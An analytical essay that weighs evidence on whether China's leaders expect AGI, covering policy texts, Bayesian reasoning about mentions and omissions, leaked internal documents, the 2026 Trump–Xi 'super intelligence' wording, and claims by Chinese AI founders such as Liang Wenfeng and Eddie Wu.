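Johnson has better evidence for his argument that Beijing wants frontier research as well as applications. In the 2017 plan, Beijing told officials to strengthen long-term research while promoting applications on a large scale, and it offered support for exploratory research that lacked consensus. So Beijing's enthusiasm for applications doesn't mean it is indifferent to frontier research. But most of the frontier research in the plan was on subjects such as machine perception, swarms and quantum computing, which a government could fund without expecting AGI.

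He also quotes a line from the opening of the AI Plus Opinions that deserves more attention than the passage on agents. The State Council expects AI to bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, changes of this kind move a society from one historical stage to the next. The 2017 plan had predicted an "overall leap" (整体跃升) in productive forces but did not mention relations of production. The stronger wording is some evidence that the leadership believes in transformative AI, or at least wants officials to prepare for it. But a Marxist could describe steam power in the same terms, so the wording isn't evidence about AGI in particular.

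### Chan's argument from silence

Chan gets more of the details right. His clearest factual error is calling the April 2023 meeting a study session. That error doesn't help his main argument, so it looks like carelessness rather than bias.

A more serious problem is that Chan interprets 通用人工智能 inconsistently. When he explains away the official texts that use the term, he says it means something like general-purpose AI. Later he asks whether Beijing could be hiding a race to AGI, and replies that officials have talked "openly" about "AGI or 通用人工智能". His examples include the 2023 Politburo meeting, the People's Daily article and the local measures, which are among the texts he has just explained away. These texts can show that Beijing is open about AGI only if they concern AGI, and in that case Beijing has paid it more attention than Chan allows.

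The same ambiguity weakens his use of omissions. If officials use 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI, we cannot infer anything about their views on AGI from a speech that omits the term, because they would not have used it for AGI anyway. The omission would not show indifference to general-purpose AI either, since AI Plus is a programme for getting most of the country to use such systems.

Helen Toner gives the best example of how little an omission can mean. In DigiChina's discussion of the April 2025 study session, she noted that the readout mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It also leaves out generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents. Yet "clearly they are not blind to recent developments", she wrote, since officials had been busy writing standards and regulations for generative AI. It would have been badly wrong to infer from the readout that China's leaders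 had no interest in large language models, so the same inference about AGI is unreliable too.

Toner still gave the omissions some weight. She thought the leaders did not want to put these newer subjects at the centre, at least in front of an outside audience and perhaps in their own thinking. She also noted that the lecturer they chose, Zheng Nanning, made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition rather than in the areas that are now booming. The choice of Zheng is reasonable but weak evidence, because the Party may choose a lecturer for seniority or political reliability.

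Someone defending Chan could reply that other documents make the leaders' interest in large language models obvious, whereas official texts rarely mention AGI at all. This is a good reply, because Toner's point explains the omission of AGI from one readout but not the whole pattern. To judge the pattern, an analyst has to consider whether the drafters of each document would have mentioned AGI if the leaders expected it. The AI Plus Opinions are mostly instructions for spreading AI through particular sectors. A government that was also pursuing AGI could easily leave it out of such a document, much as a plan for connecting villages to the grid might leave out fusion research.

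Searching for a term can also miss passages that express the same idea in other words. The 2017 plan calls for research into shared international problems such as 机器人异化 ("robot alienation"). The plan does not define the phrase, but philosophers use 异化 for things people make that become separate from them or dominate them. The phrase may allude to machines escaping human control, or it may only have been fashionable. A search for "AGI" or 通用人工智能 would miss it.

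Chan's best argument from silence is that Chinese policy documents give timelines for adopting AI, but not for an explosive take-off in its capabilities. AI Plus sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and a government that foresaw machines doing most mental work by 2035 would presumably plan for it somewhere. This omission is stronger evidence than the others because such documents normally include dates. But officials might not want to publish the year they expected office workers to lose their jobs. Synced also shows that someone could expect rapid progress and find nothing in AI Plus to contradict it. Its article cites an estimate by METR, an American research group, that the length of task AI agents can handle was doubling about every seven months. It says that at that rate agents could do many month-long tasks by the end of 2028, and uses this forecast to argue that the 90 per cent adoption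 target is realistic.

Chan's article came out a few weeks before the Five-Year Plan, so it doesn't cover the plan's clause on exploring development paths for general AI. Anyone who now cites him on the scarcity of official mentions should add that clause. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, described the plan's signals on AGI as sparse but "equally tellingly, existent". She thinks Beijing regards AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers but isn't staking the country's future on it.

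The clause fits slightly poorly with Chan's view that official texts mean general-purpose AI, since companies were already selling general-purpose models in 2026 and did not need a path to them. But 发展路径 ("development paths") can also mean ways of expanding something that exists. CCID's slides on the "general AI industry" cover products already on sale, and one chapter title uses almost the same phrase, 产业发展路径 ("paths for developing the industry").

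### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a mention or an omission should change an analyst's mind. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the leadership expects transformative AI soon, or odds of 1 to 4. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how probable it would be if the leaders do expect this, and how probable it would be if they don't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

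The analyst first reads a Politburo readout on AI that makes no clear reference to AGI. Readouts are short and general, so the drafters would probably have left AGI out whatever the leaders believed. Suppose the chance of this omission is 80 per cent if the leaders expect transformative AI soon and 95 per cent if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, and the analyst's estimate of the chance that they expect it soon falls from 20 per cent to about 17.

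Suppose instead that the analyst finds the words "general AI" in a broad policy document, with no definition. The chance of this might be 50 per cent if the leaders expect transformative AI soon and 35 per cent if they don't. The second figure is fairly high because people in China often use the term for existing products. In June 2024 an article in China Electronics News (2024) said that AI had already entered the stage of "general AI", represented by large models, and put China's large-model market in 2023 at $2.1 billion. A government with no view about human-level machines might use the term in the same way. With these probabilities, the likelihood ratio is only 1.43, and the estimate rises from 20 per cent to about 26.

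| Evidence (illustrative) | Chance if leaders expect transformative AI soon | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio | 20 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout with no clear reference to AGI | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |
| Policy document with an undefined mention of general AI | 50% | 35% | 1.43 | 26% |
| Readout with a clear reference to AGI | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |

The last row follows from the first. If a readout has an 80 per cent chance of silence when the leaders expect transformative AI soon, it has a 20 per cent chance of a clear reference, against 5 per cent when they don't. Such a reference would raise the estimate to 50 per cent. A clear mention of AGI in a readout can therefore be very informative even when silence would be almost uninformative.

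Other analysts would choose other numbers. But an omission can lower the estimate much only if the drafters would probably have mentioned the subject when the leaders held the belief. Suppose, to use Chan's point about dates, that the absence of any deadline for AGI is 60 per cent likely if the leaders expect transformative AI soon and 90 per cent likely if they don't. The estimated probability that they expect it soon then falls only from 20 per cent to 14 per cent.

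### Copies of the same phrase

An analyst who finds "general AI" in ten documents could wrongly reach near certainty from weak evidence by applying the ratio of 1.43 ten times. The ten ratios multiply to about 35, which would raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 90.

The calculation is valid only if the documents are independent, meaning that once we know what the leaders believe, finding the phrase in one document doesn't make it more likely in the next. Chinese policy documents aren't independent, because ministries and local governments repeat a phrase because the Politburo used it. If they are equally likely to do so whether or not the leaders expect transformative AI soon, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate stays at 26 per cent however many copies the analyst finds.

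Chongqing's municipal government gave an example of such copying on 31 July 2026. Its AI plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for "new-generation AI terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 90 per cent adoption by 2030. The State Council's target has the same year and percentage and nearly identical wording, with "intelligent terminals" in place of "AI terminals". Johnson counts agents as AGI, so he could add Chongqing to his list of governments pursuing it. But Chongqing's officials could have taken the target from the State Council's document without intending to pursue AGI.

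Copies can sometimes provide evidence. Leaders who expect transformative AI soon might press local officials a little harder, so that each official has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the phrase instead of 85 per cent. Nine copies of one original would then raise the estimate from 26 per cent to about 37 per cent. That is still far below 90 per cent, and the increase depends on a difference in pressure that outsiders can hardly measure.

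Sceptics can make the same mistake by treating omissions as independent. Ten omissions, each with the ratio of 0.84, would then reduce the estimate from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent. But drafters who follow the same approved wording will leave out the same things, so most of those omissions have a common cause.

Commentators also repeat one another. Toner, Chan and the translator of the PLA Daily article all point out that the April 2025 readout does not mention AGI, but that is still only one omission. Chan credits ChinaTalk with the point about the People's Daily article, and the translator then cites Chan as reinforcing the sceptical case. They agree partly because they read each other, so an analyst who counted them as three independent sources would be too confident.

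### When a mention or an omission is informative

A mention is most informative when the wording is new, because the drafters can't have copied it. The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 is therefore more informative than all the local documents that repeated its term. A local document can still contain something new. Shanghai's notice of April 2025 divided general AI into five branches that are not in the Politburo's sentence, which is evidence that somebody in Shanghai, though not necessarily in the leadership, had thought about the subject.

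An omission is informative when the document would normally cover the subject. The one-year work report normally wouldn't cover general AI, so the term's absence in 2026 shows little beyond a lack of urgency. An omission would be more informative if the State Council replaced the 2017 plan and left general AI out of the new list of research topics, or if the next Five-Year Plan dropped the clause, because the drafters would probably have had a reason to remove existing wording.

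The same test applies in reverse to mentions. A line about general AI in a research plan is unsurprising, since research plans list many things that may never happen. A mention in an employment or pensions plan would be much stronger evidence, because officials who write those plans have little reason to discuss a technology unless they expect it to affect workers within the plan's period.

A definition also makes a mention more informative. The editor's note in the PLA Daily article describes AGI as "a form of intelligence on par with that of humans", so the term there doesn't mean only a versatile chatbot. The article's low rank still limits what it can show about Xi or the Politburo. The 2017 plan, the April 2023 readout and the Five-Year Plan come from the top but use 通用人工智能 without defining it. If the State Council adopted the newspaper's definition and set a date for reaching AGI, analysts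 would no longer have to guess which kind of AI it meant or whether it expected AGI soon.

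## Relating public statements to internal deliberation

Johnson and Chan both argue from texts that the Party chose to publish. If Xi routinely told officials one thing in private and the public another, reading those texts carefully would only make analysts more confident in their mistakes. Analysts can partly check whether he does, because a few internal texts have leaked and the Party has released others months or years later.

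### What stays out of sight

Xi gives many speeches to closed meetings, and Xinhua publishes a page or two about some of them and nothing about others. Much of what he reads is also secret. State news agencies and research institutes write internal reference reports (内参, neican) for officials, and only the most senior people receive the most sensitive ones. In a 2015 article for Asian Survey, Wen-Hsuan Tsai described how a leader's handwritten comment on such a report can start a new policy. If an adviser ever persuaded Xi that AGI was close, the best evidence might be his comment on a report that outsiders will never see.

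The Party's commissions and leading groups, which coordinate policy across ministries, also work mostly in private. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023 and headed by Ding Xuexiang, publishes very little. Military planning is even more secret. In January 1993 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, gave the armed forces a new strategy in a speech that the Party published in his *Selected Works* in 2006. With the same 13-year delay, outsiders would read a 2025 directive on military AI in 2038.

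Leaders' private remarks occasionally become public by accident. In September 2025, a live microphone at a Beijing parade picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and predictions that people might live to 150 this century. No comparable recording about AI has surfaced, and one might show only that Xi had heard a prediction and thought it worth repeating.

### Masks and instructions

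Analysts tend to assume one of two models of how public texts relate to private views. In the mask model, leaders publish what they want rivals and citizens to believe, and share their real aims only with trusted colleagues. ChinaTalk's Believer relies on this model when he dismisses Ding's remark about competition as diplomacy. In the instruction model, public texts have to show officials roughly what the leaders want, because most of the Party's 100 million or so members never see a classified document and can't carry out a policy that nobody has explained to them.

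If public texts are masks, internal texts should often contradict them about the direction of policy. If public texts are instructions, internal texts should agree with them about direction but be franker about reasons, targets and methods.

### Document No. 9

In April 2013 the Central Committee's General Office sent Party committees a notice about ideology that became known as Document No. 9. Its drafters listed seven dangerous trends, including support for constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and a free press. A Chinese-language magazine outside the mainland published the text that year, and the website ChinaFile translated it. A Beijing court later sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for leaking it, and an appeal court reduced the sentence to five.

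Xi had raised liberals' hopes in December 2012 with a public speech on the importance of implementing the constitution. Reading it as a promise of constitutional government would have been a serious mistake, but there was also public evidence against that reading. Xi insisted on the Party's leadership in the same speech, and the campaign against constitutionalism soon became public. In May 2013 a magazine published by Qiushi ran an article arguing that constitutionalism belonged to capitalism, not socialism.

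The Party was as hostile to liberal ideas in public as in private, but it withheld the full list and some embarrassing details. For example, the drafters complained about people who made a fuss over officials disclosing their assets, while Xi was publicly campaigning against corruption.

### The Xinjiang Papers

In November 2019 the New York Times reported on 403 pages of leaked documents about the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The documents included secret speeches that Xi gave in 2014 after a series of deadly attacks. He told officials to use the "organs of dictatorship" and show "absolutely no mercy". He also argued that rapid economic growth had not brought order to the region.

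Xinhua's report on the Party's May 2014 meeting about Xinjiang omitted the harshest language, but included Xi's demand for "nets spread from the earth to the sky" to catch terrorists and described stability as the overall goal of policy there. An attentive reader would have expected a severe crackdown, though probably not the detention of hundreds of thousands of people. Xi was milder in some of his private remarks, telling officials not to discriminate against Uyghurs and to respect their right to worship.

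The mask model better fits what Beijing told foreigners about the Xinjiang camps. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a United Nations committee in Geneva that there were no re-education centres. Two months later the Xinjiang government wrote "vocational training" centres into its regulations. By then the researcher Adrian Zenz had documented many of the camps from the construction tenders and job advertisements that local officials needed to build and staff them.

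### Speeches published late

Qiushi regularly publishes Xi's speeches long after he gives them. On 15 February 2020 it released one from 3 February, in which he told the Standing Committee that he had issued demands about the new coronavirus at its meeting on 7 January. Xinhua's readout of the January meeting had not mentioned the virus. Leaders may therefore have discussed a subject even if the readout omits it. But Xi had a motive to publish the claim, since critics were accusing him of acting too late, and the speech does not show how seriously he took the virus in January.

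In April 2020 Xi told the Party's top economic commission that China should make international production chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. The Party's own journal, Qiushi, published this about six months later, presumably because officials needed to know about it. Someone who accepts the mask model would expect the Party to hide such a strategic aim.

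The delay before publication can be much longer. In January 2013 Xi told new members of the Central Committee that capitalism would eventually die out and socialism would win, but only after a very long time. Qiushi published the passage in 2019, in what it described as part of the speech. Xinhua's 2013 report had focused on his instruction not to use the reform era to discredit the Mao era, or the reverse. Even Qiushi's versions are edited, so a later text can show that a readout left something out, but other material may still be missing.

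### What the comparisons support

These cases favour the instruction model, with large exceptions. Internal texts were harsher and more specific than public ones but mostly consistent with them. The sample is biased. The documents people risk prison to leak tend to be shocking, which exaggerates the difference between private and public language. Qiushi prints what the leadership is happy for people to read, which makes the difference look smaller. None of these texts records leaders arguing among themselves. Xi was addressing officials, and may have sounded more confident or severe than he did with his closest colleagues.

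The instruction model also works better for policies that many people must carry out. In January 1955 Mao and his colleagues secretly decided to develop nuclear weapons. Less than two weeks later he told the Finnish ambassador that American atom bombs could not frighten the Chinese people, and gave no hint that he wanted his own. A fairly small group of scientists and officials could start the bomb programme, whereas AI Plus requires action from officials across the country. A secret AGI project might be more like the bomb programme, because the people supplying its electricity and computers would not need to know its purpose.

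Even when the instruction model is right, a provincial governor can learn from a text that the leadership wants factories to adopt AI without learning whether Xi expects AGI in 2030 or 2060.

### Fuller versions of Xi's remarks on AI

A fuller text of Xi's remarks at either AI study session would be more useful than another reading of the readouts. Qiushi has published such texts on related subjects, printing his October 2021 study-session speech on the digital economy the following January and his February 2023 speech on basic research that summer. Johnson and Chan both rely on the readout of the April 2025 AI session, and neither cites a fuller text.

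In July 2025 Xi asked a closed-door conference on urban policy whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The official readout left the question out, but People's Daily reported it a couple of days later. Xi was blunter than in the study-session readouts and evidently worried about wasteful duplication. But the remark doesn't show how important he thinks AI is, because a leader could want fewer provinces building data centres either because he thought AI was overrated or because he wanted the chips to go to the best sites.

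### What the leaders have been told

Outsiders know a little more about the advice that senior politicians receive. On 26 October 2018, five days before the Politburo's first study session on AI, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Its chairman at the time, Li Zhanshu, also sat on the Politburo's separate Standing Committee. The legislature published Tan's lecture, and DigiChina translated it into English.

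Tan said that AI had produced specialists but no generalists, and that general AI was still at an early stage. He reused much of this material in a signed article for Qiushi in February 2019, where he called the move from specialised to general AI an inevitable trend and a major challenge. He cited DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's ambition to build general AI that could solve all the world's problems, and noted that Microsoft had set up a general AI laboratory.

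Four years before ChatGPT, at least one member of the leadership had very probably heard a respected scientist treat general AI as a real but distant research goal. This weakens any claim that the idea was new to China's leaders in 2023. It doesn't show that Li agreed, or that Gao Wen told the Politburo the same thing five days later. Tan's views are also weak evidence of what scientists have told the leaders since ChatGPT.

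### Reports from unofficial dialogues

Some Western claims about Chinese thinking come from Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts, often including retired officials. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that American AI companies had secretly met Chinese experts in Geneva the year before. The Venice statement, which Singer thought might have influenced Xi, came from another series of these dialogues.

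People who attend meetings with Chinese experts can ask follow-up questions, which readers of a readout cannot. For example, they can ask whether a professor who says "general AI" means a chatbot or a machine that could do a professor's job. But confidentiality usually prevents anyone else from checking their accounts. The Chinese experts may need permission to attend and may have to report back, so they have reason to stay close to the official line. Organisers who care about AI risk also tend to invite people who share their concern.

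A foreign participant's report from a meeting that "the Chinese are worried about losing control" is good evidence about the Chinese attendees. It is evidence about the leadership only if those attendees advise the leadership and are repeating what they hear from it, which is difficult for a foreigner to establish. The report deserves more weight if it includes something awkward for Beijing or predicts an official decision that other sources gave no reason to expect.

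Official talks have some of the same weaknesses. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. The Chinese delegates presumably know this and choose their words accordingly.

### Ding's remark in Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding spoke against blindly following trends or joining unrestrained competition. His listeners were foreign ministers, investors and executives, and Trump had returned to office that week. A vice premier would want to sound responsible to that audience whether or not China was racing. Three months later, in a speech mainly for Chinese officials, Xi told the Politburo to gain an early advantage in AI.

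One half of Ding's remark fits what officials heard at home better than the other. The part about not blindly following trends resembles Xi's complaint that July about provinces all choosing the same industries, so it probably reflects a real policy. The part about unrestrained international competition is harder to match with any domestic instruction. If Beijing had wanted officials to hold back for the sake of international restraint, it would have had to tell them, but through AI Plus it told them to adopt AI faster. Anyone who quotes the remark as evidence that China has decided not to race is therefore relying on the half with less support.

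### "Super intelligence" at the September 2026 summit

On 22 September 2026, two days before he met Xi in Washington, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI. He thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the talks he posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reported. The White House went further, claiming in a fact sheet that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

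China's list of outcomes kept the ordinary term, "artificial intelligence". The Hong Kong news site HK01 compared the two governments' accounts and found that they gave the same new dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua called it 中美人工智能对话, the "China-US AI dialogue". Both accounts included a channel for reporting incidents.

A reporter then asked the Foreign Ministry about the American wording. According to the text on Qiushi's website, a spokesperson replied that China takes the American position seriously and respects the American side's formulation (重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法). State media published at least two English versions, one in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) and one in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial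 intelligence'*.

| Text | Its own name for the technology | What it records about the new name |
|---|---|---|
| White House fact sheet | "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it |
| Chinese list of outcomes | 人工智能 (AI) | Nothing |
| Foreign Ministry's answer in Chinese | 人工智能 (AI) | China respects the American side's 提法 |
| Xinhua in English | "artificial intelligence" | China "respects their choice of the term" |
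| Global Times in English | "artificial intelligence" | China "respects the phrase used by the US side" |

The spokesperson called "super intelligence" the American side's 提法 (set phrase), which treated it as Washington's official wording and left Beijing's unchanged. Xinhua's word "choice" is not in the Chinese, but it conveys the same distance from the term. The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that the parties could discuss further and "seek consensus" (寻求共识). The Chinese doesn't specify what the consensus would be about. If it includes the name, the sentence is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that the two sides had already agreed on a name.

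Beijing did not contradict Trump outright, so Xi may well have smiled or said something polite about the name. A guest would probably do that whether he expected superintelligence within five years or thought the idea absurd. Trump was also only giving his impression, formed through an interpreter, of how Xi reacted to Trump's own idea.

Even if the White House's version were entirely accurate, it would prove little about Xi's views on superintelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including products already on sale. By agreeing to the term, Xi would have accepted a new name for AI without endorsing any forecast about it. The Chinese for Trump's phrase, 超级智能, is also the usual word for superintelligence in the strict sense of systems that far surpass people, so a reader of a Chinese report of the summit could easily think that the two presidents had discussed such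 systems.

American texts now create the same problem. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a story from the US government's broadcaster VOA, says China's armed forces have sought to use "SI" to speed up military decisions. The story's explanation of the abbreviation makes clear that this means ordinary military AI. Without that explanation, the sentence would seem to say that the Chinese military was trying to use superintelligence.

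### What the dialogue produced

The first round of talks took place before the summit, as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September in an account of the eighth round of those negotiations. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. The newspaper reported in November that the governments had set the next round for the 27th.

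In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also said the two countries were setting up the channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would count. Bessent's remarks show what Washington hoped to discuss, but a Chinese official could agree to compare tests solely out of concern about cyberattacks.

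When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had used nearly the same words about control at the World AI Conference in July, so the phrase is becoming a standard part of his message to foreigners. The term "super intelligence" does not appear in the readout.

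American officials again attributed more to Xi than China published. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also cited a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted AI regulations. It would be surprising if Trump wanted them, because he had told the United Nations in September that he firmly opposed regulating AI.

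Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits his public position on human control and Beijing has accepted something similar before. When Xi met Joe Biden in November 2024, both governments published their agreement that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This makes Bessent's account more plausible, but it also makes China's silence in 2026 more noticeable. Beijing may have thought the new commitment too broad to put in writing, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound like a specific promise. Until a Chinese text includes the military agreement, an analyst can safely attribute to Xi only the general statement about human control.

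## Using the words of company founders and scientists

Chinese founders talk about AGI much more freely than Chinese officials do, so an analyst who finds little in the official texts may be tempted to quote founders instead. The substitution usually happens in small steps. A founder says that his company is aiming for AGI, a writer reports that "China's AI leaders" are aiming for it, and someone summarising the writer says that China is, though none of them has given any evidence about the government.

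### Liang Wenfeng's "destination"

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "Our destination is AGI" in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer asks why the company designed its own model architecture when most Chinese firms copied Meta's Llama. Liang replies that copying makes sense for a company that wants to launch applications quickly, but that DeepSeek wants AGI and so needs new architectures to get stronger models out of limited resources. He was explaining an engineering decision, and nothing in his answer concerns the government.

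Elsewhere in the interview, Liang described himself as an exception. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, Chinese investors and big technology companies all thought the gap was too wide and chose to work on applications. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, and said even his own company had no agreed route to it. The interview is good evidence that one important founder wanted AGI, and some evidence that most of his peers were doing something else.

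Liang had less reason than most founders to exaggerate. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek, and he told the interviewer that money had never been the problem, whereas bans on advanced chips were. He did need to recruit, and he said that the hardest problems attract the best people, which gave him some reason to talk up AGI. But 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reports him calling AGI probably one of the hardest things to attempt next, well before DeepSeek was famous. Three years later, when he was raising outside money, he told investors that AGI research would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). His stated goal stayed the same while his incentives changed, so he probably means it.

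In late July 2026 someone leaked what appeared to be minutes of a long meeting between Liang and investors. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* described the document as a PDF "claiming to be the transcript". According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leak reportedly made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that much of it is genuine. ChinaTalk found that he had partly accepted the role of national champion and spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing China's dependence on foreign hardware. It also noted that the dangers of AGI never came up.

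In the minutes, Liang said that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. Sceptics could mistake this for proof that Beijing has no interest in his goal, but ChinaTalk advises against taking it literally, because he was probably assuring investors that he would be careful with their money. The state's AI investment fund had in fact just contributed 1 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan he raised, according to Sinocism (2026). Such a small stake is weak evidence of the government's views on AGI, since the state might simply have wanted a share in a famous company.

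### What the word is worth to a business

Founders other than Liang often have stronger commercial reasons to talk about AGI. A grand goal attracts researchers and can raise a company's valuation. It may also please officials if the founder presents it as a service to the nation.

Chinese projects sometimes use "AGI" as little more than a label. Qian examined "Way to AGI", a Chinese wiki with more than 2 million visitors, and found that it mostly teaches people to build and sell simple AI products. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, and only three of the 129 foreign sources it recommends focus explicitly on AGI. Its list of 26 leading figures in AI includes Liang, but the quotation it chose from him is about open source. Someone who tried to measure China's interest in AGI by counting the projects and events with "AGI" in their names would instead measure how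 fashionable the term is.

Eddie Wu of Alibaba used the term "superintelligence" seriously, but he was also selling cloud computing. On 24 September 2025 he told Alibaba Cloud's annual conference that AI would first learn from people, then assist them by acting on its own, and finally surpass them by improving itself. According to the full text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he also said that superintelligence would require enormous computing power, that perhaps only five or six cloud platforms in the world could supply it, and that Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan on infrastructure and planned to spend more.

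His definition of success also changed during 2025. Early in the year he called AGI Alibaba's "ultimate goal", according to ChinaTalk. He reasoned that because wages made up half of the world's GDP, a system that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. By September the ultimate goal had become superintelligence.

In an introduction to Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, ChinaTalk's editor wrote that Wu seemed sincere, but thought the best explanation for the new tone was probably the jump in Alibaba's share price, which followed the growth of its cloud business and its spending plans. Afra sees a larger change in Wu's speech, which returned to the kind of grand vision that big Chinese technology firms had given up. They had turned to talking about compliance after Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in 2020 and the authorities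 stopped his company Ant from going public.

This history makes the speech some evidence about the state. Executives who had watched what happened to Ma would think carefully about what was safe to say, so Wu presumably expected Beijing to tolerate a speech about superintelligence. Zhang (2025) reported that Wu returned to the subject in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. But Beijing could have tolerated Wu's forecast without believing it.

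### From Wu to the "Party-state"

Matthew Johnson, who argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy, takes much more from Wu's speech. In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, he cites DeepSeek's R1 model and Wu's remarks and concludes in the same sentence that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". R1 showed what a Chinese company could build, while Wu was a chief executive telling his customers what he wanted them to think. His remarks would reflect the Party-state's view only if its leaders had come to share his opinion or if he was repeating theirs.

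Johnson gives no evidence that Wu had persuaded anyone in the leadership. He does argue that companies align their strategies with national directives, which would mean that Wu was relaying the Party's views. But Wu didn't mention the Party, the government or AI Plus, although the State Council had issued its Opinions on AI Plus only a month earlier. An executive who wanted to show that he was following official policy would very probably have cited the Opinions.

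Johnson also omits a qualifier when he quotes Wu, from a report by the business outlet Equal Ocean, as saying that "AGI is a certainty". In the longer Chinese passage in Chan's article, the phrase 现在在行业看来 ("now, in the industry's view") comes just before this claim. Wu was describing what he took to be the AI industry's opinion, but Johnson presented it as evidence of the Party-state's. The mistake is easy to make from the English versions of the speech published by Geopolitechs and Afra, in which AGI "now appears inevitable" without any indication of whose view this is.

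### Founders who complicate the picture

A company leader's prediction that he will reach AGI means little if he leaves the definition open. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng says AGI has been Zhipu's goal since the day the company began, a statement that could easily put him on a list of Chinese leaders racing to AGI. But he also thinks that AGI has no authoritative definition and that people can probably achieve it as long as they define it sensibly. He mentions average human performance across a range of abilities as one definition, yet he also describes a five-stage path to AGI that ends in full consciousness, which is a very different standard.

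When the interviewer also asked Zhang what the United States and China were competing over, he answered that they were following different paths. American companies concentrate capital in a few firms and aim for the frontier, he said, while China finds it much harder to concentrate resources this way and its policymakers talk about applying AI in every industry. Zhang has committed his own company to AGI, but he describes a government with other priorities. He was speaking to the founder of an investment platform, and Zhipu has many state customers, so he had good reason to present China's path as the efficient one. Still, his description of policy counts against quoting him as evidence that Beijing is racing.

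Robin Li of Baidu gets less attention in arguments that China is racing. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that today's best AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Li also has an interest in saying this, because few people consider Baidu's model the best in China and he gains if customers think that having the most advanced model matters less than having useful products.

In December 2024 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, predicted AGI within about seven years, but he was steering his company towards cheap models and applications (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). Lee evidently saw no contradiction in expecting AGI and leaving others to build it, and a government could take the same position.

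Opinions also change quickly. About a year before DeepSeek's success, the investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI delusional. In February 2025, he said the company was almost making him believe in AGI. Quoting either remark without its date would misrepresent him.

Several of these companies took part in the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing in January 2026, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* provides an abridged translation. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI made the most visionary statement, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. Other speakers talked more about what they lacked. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with American models might be widening, since the best American systems are closed and outsiders can't easily compare them. His warning is more credible because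 Zhipu had just listed its shares, which gave him a reason to say the opposite.

Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the US might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China and that serving customers took up most of what his side had. He said this less than four months after Wu had promised superintelligence on Alibaba's behalf. His remark suggests that Alibaba's researchers were not treating superintelligence as their top priority, though it doesn't show that Wu was insincere.

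### What a meeting with Xi or Li Qiang shows

Johnson's argument depends on founders' beliefs having some way to reach the leadership, and meetings are the obvious candidate. Liang attended a discussion with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 and a symposium with Xi on 17 February.

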